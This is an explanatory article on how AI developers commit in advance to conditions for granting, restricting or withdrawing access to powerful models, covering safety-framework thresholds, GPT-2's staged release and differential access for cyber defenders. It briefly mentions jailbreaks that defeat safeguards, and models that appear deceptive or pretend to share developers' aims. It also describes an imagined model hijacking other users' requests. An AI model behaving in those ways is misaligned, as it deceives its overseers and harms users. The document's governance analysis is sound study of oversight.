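# AI developers' advance commitments on granting and withdrawing access to powerful models

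## What an advance commitment on access is

Companies that build large AI models decide who may use them. They sell some models to the public at once, and keep others inside the company for months or release them first to a handful of outside organisations. An access commitment is a developer's advance statement of the conditions under which a group will gain or lose access to a model. The best-known examples are in safety frameworks, the policies in which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind link dangerous capabilities to the protections a model must have. Narrower examples include a promise to open a model to security researchers after a round of testing, or a contract term under which a supplier may suspend a customer. The practical question about any of these commitments is whether the company later acts differently because of it.

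An advance commitment on access sets a condition on a later decision to grant or withdraw access to a model, so that decision can honour the commitment or breach it. An ordinary release decision concerns one model at one moment. A company that simply releases a model has not said what would lead it to withdraw it, or what requirements the next model must meet.

An advance commitment on access also differs from a usage policy, which sets rules for customers rather than the developer, such as a ban on spam. The two overlap where a developer states that it will close a user's account for a particular breach. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how OpenAI sorted the uses of GPT-3, an early commercial language model, into those it generally considered safe, those it disallowed and those it would evaluate case by case. A business in the case-by-case group could expect a review but had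 no way of knowing what it would need to do to be approved.

### The six parts

A commitment that outsiders can hold a company to has six parts: the group whose access changes, the trigger, the action the developer will take, the person or body that decides, the evidence that counts, and the escape clause. The trigger is the event or finding that puts the commitment into effect. The escape clause is wording that lets the developer change, waive or reinterpret its promise.

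Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and writes this invented clause about it:

> We will make the model available to trusted security professionals once we are confident that appropriate safeguards are in place. We may adjust access as circumstances change.

Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, monitoring and identity checks. An outsider can check almost nothing in the clause. A hospital's IT department, for example, cannot tell whether it belongs to the group. The trigger is the company's own confidence, which the company itself judges, and the text mentions no evidence. The last sentence sets no limits on the developer, which would keep its word even if it never opened the model, or opened it and closed it days later.

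A more precise version might run:

> If Firm A spends 200 hours trying to extract working attack code from the model and fails, we will give access to the hospitals and electricity companies on our published list within 30 days. Our head of security will make the decision and publish it with Firm A's summary. If anyone demonstrates a universal jailbreak to us, we will suspend access for everyone on the list within 24 hours. The board may waive this clause by recorded vote and will publish its reasons within seven days.

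A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The hospital can now check whether the commitment covers it. A journalist can count the days, compare Firm A's summary with the decision, and ask whoever reported the jailbreak when they sent the email. The board can still get out of the commitment, but doing so leaves a record. An outsider still can't judge from this whether 200 hours is enough or whether Firm A is competent. A developer could also write a very exact clause whose conditions would never be met, and so never break it.

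Published proposals tend to be clearer about some parts of a commitment than others. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers could pull back a model after release, gives a short example about biological weapons that covers the group, the trigger and the action. The trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless agent using similar capabilities. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, restricts the model to a list of safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem.

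O'Brien and colleagues let each company decide how to divide authority over access, but they describe several options. Software can act alone where a human would be too slow. Several people can each have the power to call a stop, as on Toyota's production line, where any worker could pull a cord to halt it. In one of their imagined incidents, a model hijacks other users' requests, and the leader of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep, because the written plan allows it. An outside body could also hold some of the authority. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who receives early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after reporting unflattering findings.

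Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of the if-then commitment in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

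Nobody can test that directly, because doing so would mean making the weapon. Testers can give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is cheap. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. Even a failure may mislead if the testers prompted the model badly or gave it too few tools. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, which would require the protections once tests suggest that the capability is near.

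He also proposed wording for an escape clause under which a developer may stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. This condition is easier to check than "as circumstances change" because it depends on a fact about the rival, though the developer would still judge how close the rival was.

### Levels of access

The action in a commitment usually moves a group from one level of access to another. The narrowest level is internal deployment, in which only the developer's own staff and systems use the model. The next is access for outside testers, who receive the model to study it. Verified access has fewer restrictions, but only people or organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked can get it. General release opens the model to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms. The broadest level is publication of the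 weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, which anyone can then download, run and alter.

A commitment can also cover the narrowest of these levels. In Karnofsky's example, a developer that cannot protect a dangerous model's weights from terrorists should not even store the model, let alone sell it.

The main divide is between the last level and all the earlier ones, which Shevlane calls structured access. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the model through an online service without giving them what they would need to rebuild it. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Software is both a tool and a piece of information, and a developer can lend the tool while keeping the information. A developer that shares the information cannot take it back, and recipients can pass it on.

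Partial sharing does not solve the problem. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. The researchers published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not make it work or found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them a complete working model.

To withhold a model's weights, a developer must also keep them secure. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). After the leak, Stability AI could no longer keep any promise about who would get the weights or when.

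While the developer keeps control of a model, it has many ways to restrict access without switching the model off. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs, removing the ability to browse the web or run other tools, and barring high-stakes uses, with full shutdown as the most extreme option. A commitment only to "restrict access" could mean any of these.

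Shevlane acknowledges an obvious drawback of structured access, which is that it concentrates power in the company that runs the service. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say over how others use it. His point about open publication is fair, but the company's decisions are no more accountable until somebody sets the rules for access.

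### Why make the promise beforehand

The usual argument for committing in advance is that developers can set stricter terms before they are under pressure to release. By launch day the developer has spent the money, customers are waiting and a rival may be weeks behind. O'Brien and colleagues warn that competition gives companies a reason to play down risks so that they can release sooner. A year earlier, with no product to delay, the developer has less to lose by being strict.

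Pressure against withdrawing a model can keep growing after launch. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either by then. They expect companies to be less willing to withdraw a model once customers have built it into their own services, because a shutdown could break them and drive the customers to a competitor.

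Other people can also plan around a promise. Customers who know what would trigger a withdrawal can keep a fallback ready, and O'Brien and colleagues want developers to state in contracts that access may be withdrawn. They also suggest exceptions to any guarantee of uninterrupted service, so that a company isn't under contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model. Staff can see from a commitment what they must finish before models reach a given capability. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic had to greatly expand hiring for its security and testing teams to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own requirements in time.

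A conditional promise is also politically useful because people can sign it whether they expect dangerous models next year or never. Sceptics can agree to it because they expect it to require little beyond some testing.

Such a promise may not hold under commercial pressure. Karnofsky, who supports voluntary commitments, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that nobody should expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run. He saw them as a way to try out rules that governments might later enforce.

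### The case against

Rules written early may not suit the risks that emerge. Karnofsky concedes that many current tests and protections could look misguided after another year or two of learning, and that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of. Some harms build up through many small incidents, without any single event that could serve as a trigger. If a trigger is set too low, a developer may withdraw a model on a false alarm and harm its customers for no benefit. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for releasing risk policies early and improving them by iteration, as companies do with products. Iteration can correct poorly suited rules, but it also lets a company loosen a policy just before the policy would restrict it.

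The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that someone writing triggers for a pause in 2020 might well have included a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. It says that models have since done such things, or come close, and that developers did not pause. It asks companies to honour the promises they would have made. An imagined promise is easy to word in hindsight, and a real author in 2020 might have set a higher bar. But the example shows that a warning sign can come to seem normal by the time it arrives, which is a reason to write the trigger down early.

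A rigid rule can also keep a useful tool from defenders. Under the invented clause above, hospitals lose access when someone finds a universal jailbreak, even though the hospitals are not the danger. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. If everyone is shut out, attackers may still get similar abilities by stealing a model, building one or downloading weights that someone else has published, which could leave defenders worse off than their attackers.

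Differential access is a response to this problem. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines it as a strategy that shapes who can use cyber-capable models to favour defenders over attackers. Low-risk capabilities go out widely, with active encouragement to adopt them, riskier ones go to users the developer has checked, and the most dangerous go to a few selected defenders. An access commitment that follows this strategy has separate triggers for separate groups, so a finding that closes the model to the public does not have to close it to a power company.

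Some critics doubt that sorting users is worthwhile. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that defence is still a matter of finding and patching bugs before attackers exploit them, and that there are better strategies than tiering access to the leading models. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that controlled access may slow the spread of offensive capabilities but is unlikely to last. If that is right, a commitment to hold a model back gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use it. A Lawfare article by the originators of the term "differential access" makes a related criticism, that neither Anthropic's small group of users nor OpenAI's broader, tiered programme came with a concrete plan for using access to protect the organisations that most need protection.

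### GPT-2, 2019

In an early and much-discussed case, OpenAI specified very little in advance. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and withheld it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to fear that people might use the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and faked social media posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and published a much smaller version. It released three larger versions over the next nine months.

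| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI had stated beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A general expectation, in its 2018 charter, that safety concerns would reduce publishing |
| May | 355 million | Only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months |
| August | 774 million | That it hoped research would give it the confidence to publish larger models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A "current plan" to release in a few months, which misuse or partners' findings could change |

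The model sizes come from Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues' *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process. OpenAI's earlier posts gave slightly lower counts for the smaller models. *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (ADTmag, 2019) confirms that the last release came on 5 November.

In May OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" and began sharing the larger versions with outside partners. It judged the misuse risk of the 355-million-parameter version substantially lower than that of the full model, and believed that many others could already train something similar. It listed the factors it had considered, including ease of use, the likelihood of replication and demand for beneficial uses, but gave no threshold for any of them that would determine whether it released a model.

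OpenAI had set no standard of evidence for releasing GPT-2, and it later interpreted similar research in two different ways. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that its research partners at Cornell University had found that 72 percent of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported Cornell's credibility scores as 6.91 out of 10 for the full model and 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Both interpretations are defensible, since the second concerned only the added risk, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known beforehand which one it would use.

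The condition attached in August had the same weakness, since OpenAI had never specified what kind of finding would stop the full release. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI reported this finding in the post announcing the full release, where it also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

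OpenAI described the November release as a continuation of its "original staged release plan". The February announcement contains no such plan, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that the company "revised its stance" in May. The plan was therefore at most six months old in November, and OpenAI stated its intention to publish the largest model only after making that plan.

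Outside researchers disagreed about whether delaying GPT-2's release had helped. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated an open version after studying at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the work was too easy to copy for the delay to matter much, but saw value in the precedent.

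Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI chose which files to publish but had no control over what people did with them afterwards. If somebody had used the 774-million-parameter version for a disinformation campaign that September, OpenAI could have withheld the largest model but could not have recalled the one already in use.

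## How company safety frameworks tie release to thresholds

Safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which OpenAI did not have for GPT-2. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the developer must have stronger protections. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework late that year. OpenAI replaced its framework with a new version in April 2025, and Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026.

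### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the High level would make an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous. A model at the Critical level could open a new route with no ready precedent.

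In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. For self-improvement, one test for Critical is producing a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3,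 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

OpenAI may keep developing a model rated High if it secures the model properly, but it may not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In cybersecurity, it also needs protections against the model acting on its own before its staff use the model on a large scale. A model rated Critical requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In all three areas, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework contains no such standard, but OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

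### From a test score to a decision

Before each deployment that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as trials with human experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI decides whether the model has reached the threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not by test scores alone.

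The group then considers whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI can argue that users will not be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch abusers before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access will not use it to cause severe harm. The last argument, which OpenAI calls "trust-based access", lets it meet the condition for releasing a High model by checking identities and limiting who can use the model, even if it would be too dangerous for the general public.

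OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board may reverse it, but OpenAI does not have to wait for the board before releasing a model.

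The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises version 2 for its clearer structure and for covering the risks of misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs. That criticism fairly describes the phrase "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI suggests ways to measure safeguards, such as the time it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak or the resources testers need to succeed, but it gives no figure for any of them and calls the whole list illustrative. An outsider therefore cannot check whether OpenAI has minimised a risk sufficiently.

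### When a rival releases first

The framework's most explicit escape clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with information to support that claim.

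The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival sells a model that gives anyone working attack code, OpenAI's refusal to do the same does little to protect a hospital. But two sources of dangerous help may be worse than one, particularly if the rival's product is expensive, unreliable or unavailable in some countries. OpenAI's condition about overall risk addresses this, but OpenAI itself assesses that risk.

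The clause is narrower than Karnofsky's, which would apply when a rival was merely close to a more capable model. A public acknowledgement also gives outsiders something to look for. But rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions through the Safety Advisory Group, which routinely considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' deployments, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore decide that its own safeguards were adequate partly because of a rival's release, without formally lowering its requirements or announcing that it had done so.

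### The rewrite OpenAI announced

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, and that much of the framework dated from 2023. The company acknowledged that its existing safety assumptions had not been strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

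The new version does not appear to have come out in time for the first model that needed it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, using the same definition of Critical as version 2. OpenAI had expected, though not promised, to update the framework before that point, but version 2 gave readers no other indication of what standard a Critical model would have to meet.

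OpenAI had apparently still not published the rewrite by 18 November, when it described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before outside customers get access. It also asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These are meaningful additions, since version 2 concentrated on external release for most High models. The post is looser about who decides, because OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under version 2 the group receives the results for every covered model.

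In May, OpenAI also published a companion document to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said in the document that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's Level 3 standard

Anthropic described the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) effective from 14 May 2025 as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. It grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 had a security standard to stop people stealing the model and a deployment standard to stop customers misusing it.

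In October 2024, Anthropic changed its deployment standard to depend on who would use the system. Any system open to the general public still had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. For internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic would rely on access controls and monitoring instead. The change is in the revision history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

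Anthropic's (2026) policy updates page includes the plans the company published alongside that change. Anthropic would vet each partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the proposed use to compensate for relaxed safeguards. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might need answers that a safety classifier would block for everyone else. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic described these plans as non-binding and gave no deadline for deciding on an application and no right of appeal.

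The October 2024 revision also loosened some of Anthropic's more exact promises. After a year under the first version, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, had left basic prompting techniques out of some tests, and had not designed one set of tests to establish the safety margin its policy described. It judged the effect on safety minimal. The new version extended the interval between evaluations to six months and replaced the numerical margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed testing, which is plausible, though the old deadline made even a three-day delay easy to see.

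Anthropic also made its policy stricter by requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. Under that rule, uncertainty could be enough to require stronger protections.

### The first two activations

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so. In one trial, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

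Anthropic called its activation of Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 precautionary and provisional. The decision was less voluntary than "precautionary" suggests, because the policy required Anthropic to show that the model was safely below the threshold, and it could not. The activation is therefore reasonable evidence that the commitment influenced a release. It did not delay general access. Customers could use Opus 4 on the day Anthropic announced it, with classifiers blocking a narrow range of questions about weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not receive Level 3 protections.

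Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also narrowed the security half of the standard. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the model. Anthropic explained that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The argument fits the threat it describes, but the change also shows how a revisable policy allows a company to loosen its requirements shortly before a release.

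OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry, which it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had tested the system on problems such as troubleshooting virology experiments, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model met that definition. OpenAI's framework gave the company more discretion than Anthropic's did, since its Safety Advisory Group did not need proof that a model was below the threshold.

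OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to ChatGPT agent at launch. It trained the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, monitored related conversations in real time, and could suspend accounts. Both companies released their models with safeguards they had already prepared, so neither activation tested what they would do if the safeguards were not ready.

### What version 3 replaced

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding its thresholds harder to apply. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that reaching this conclusion required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its safety framework, a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

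Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework removed the general promise to hold back models until safeguards were adequate. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

Anthropic's own plan is still fairly concrete for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons. The company will maintain or improve its Level 3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones and exemptions for trusted users. For more advanced abilities, it commits mainly to research projects, monitoring and publication. Anthropic found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to ask what a developer would have to argue about the risk.

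Two kinds of publication support the new arrangement. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the company's models and explains why the company thinks their benefits justify their risks. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misaligned goals it does not know about. If they did have such goals, Anthropic thinks its protections would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

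Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets no probability of catastrophe at which the company would have to withhold a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. If their case for deploying depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints members of the board, must also approve the risk report. OpenAI's clause on competitors has no equivalent requirement for board approval.

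Anthropic retained two promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its overall protections match or exceed theirs.

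Neither promise covers a race in which one rival is close behind and careless, or a case where Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are, which it admits will often happen. In either case, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. This accurately describes its freedom to act, but customers and governments cannot use it to predict what Anthropic will do.

### The argument over dropping the pledge

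Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while three others with weaker protections continue, those three set the pace of development, and the careful company loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. The world could be less safe as a result, even though the careful company has reduced the risk from its own products. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

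The argument is strongest against a promise to pause indefinitely, whatever other companies do, and weaker against a short delay, which might cost a company some revenue without removing it from the field. It also assumes that the company does enough good by staying among the leading developers to outweigh the pressure it puts on competitors. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing this, though it could still be true.

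A footnote in the earlier policy had also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the United States government for regulation. Under that policy, the safeguards applied by default and Anthropic needed evidence about a reckless rival to lower them, whereas under Version 3 it needs evidence about its rivals before it is bound to delay.

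In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research organisation GovAI gave the change a mixed assessment. It welcomed the Roadmap and Risk Reports as gains in transparency, though they still depend largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice.

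That preference is reasonable if Anthropic would have broken the pledge anyway, but removing the pledge first also removed a way to hold the company to account. If Anthropic had released a model in breach of the old policy, employees and journalists could have compared the release with the text, and the company would have had to explain itself. The same release under version 3 might break no promise. How accountable the company remains depends largely on whether people read the Risk Reports critically and whether an unconvincing one would have consequences.

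Anthropic grades its own goals in public. In February 2026, it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers. The method had to match or exceed everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports success on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. However, Anthropic did not make any model's release conditional on meeting the goal.

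### A threshold met by forecast

The threshold for automated AI research has been difficult to define. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive costs (within a factor of five). Anthropic also considers it met if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

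Doubling the rate here means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Two such years would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the test requires roughly that much in one year. Doubling each researcher's output might produce much less.

Anthropic revised this test in April and July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep overall progress constant or slowing. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady overall progress might simply continue. The revision still excluded a situation that a reader of the earlier text could have counted as a trigger.

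In November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the 10 November filing, in which the company based this finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one covered only a single model, while the filing covered the company's expected progress.

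A forecast gives the company time to prepare, but outsiders cannot easily verify it. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not always spotted significant accelerations immediately and might miss one again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company was also considering another policy update to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models.

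The finding affected access less than the word "threshold" might suggest. Anthropic's plan at this level includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, alignment assessments, better internal testing and Risk Reports with outside review, but none of these is a condition for releasing a model. The two promises to delay could apply if a highly capable model is imminent, but only with the necessary evidence about competitors.

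### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta published frameworks with similar features in February 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) set "critical capability levels". Once a model reached one, Google would make it generally available only after an internal governance body had approved a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. In September 2025 Google extended this approach to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. Google also said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, a broader condition than OpenAI's competitor clause.

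Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) also used the labels High and Critical, but defined them differently. A High model would give significant help towards a catastrophic attack without fully enabling it, and Meta would not release one until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. A Critical model would "uniquely enable" such an attack, and Meta would stop developing one if it could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model may not count as Critical if competitors' models or other tools already make the same attack possible.

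| Developer and trigger | Required action | Who decides | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: High | Sufficient safeguards before deployment | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | Can adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them, subject to conditions |
| OpenAI, 2025: Critical | Safeguards during development; halt until a Critical standard exists | As above | As above |
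| Anthropic, May 2025: Level 3 threshold | Level 3 protections, with different measures for trusted users | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Could lower safeguards if a rival passed the threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, July 2026: highly capable model and a clear lead | Delay until there is a strong safety argument | As above | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
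| Anthropic, July 2026: highly capable model and careful rivals | Delay until it matches or exceeds their protections | As above | Needs strong evidence about every relevant rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: critical capability level | Approved safety case before general availability | Internal governance body | Adoption may depend on other developers |
| Meta, February 2025: High or Critical | No release at High; stop development at Critical | Senior leadership | Critical depends on what the model "uniquely" enables |

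### Withdrawing a released model

Nearly all these clauses concern models that customers do not yet have. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI does not say what finding would lead it to withdraw access to a model already in use, how quickly it would act, or which users would lose access. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it commits to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can also fast-track an urgent report to the Safety Advisory Group.

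This omission is significant because OpenAI expects its tests to miss some capabilities and treats any single evaluation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model could therefore pass every test and turn out to have High or Critical capabilities months after release. A new feature or a significant change in how OpenAI offers the model can trigger a fresh assessment, but the framework does not require OpenAI to stop access in the meantime.

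Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a clearer rule in a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". If a model needed Level 3 protections that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company could use interim measures, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold, then restore the original once it could meet the standard.

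That clause named a trigger, an action and a condition for restoring access, although Anthropic decided whether the interim measures were good enough. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay deployment in the two situations involving competitors and to report on the risks of its public models, but it sets no condition under which customers would lose a model they already use.

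## What makes an access commitment binding

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". A voluntary commitment like this binds a company only if someone can object to a breach and impose consequences for it. Depending on the case, that could be a board, a shareholder, a customer, a state attorney general or the European Commission. The harder problem is that a company can often change the commitment before doing what the old wording prohibited.

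### Company governance

Employees are most likely to notice that a company has broken its own policy. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect whoever made the report from retaliation and update the board on reports every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

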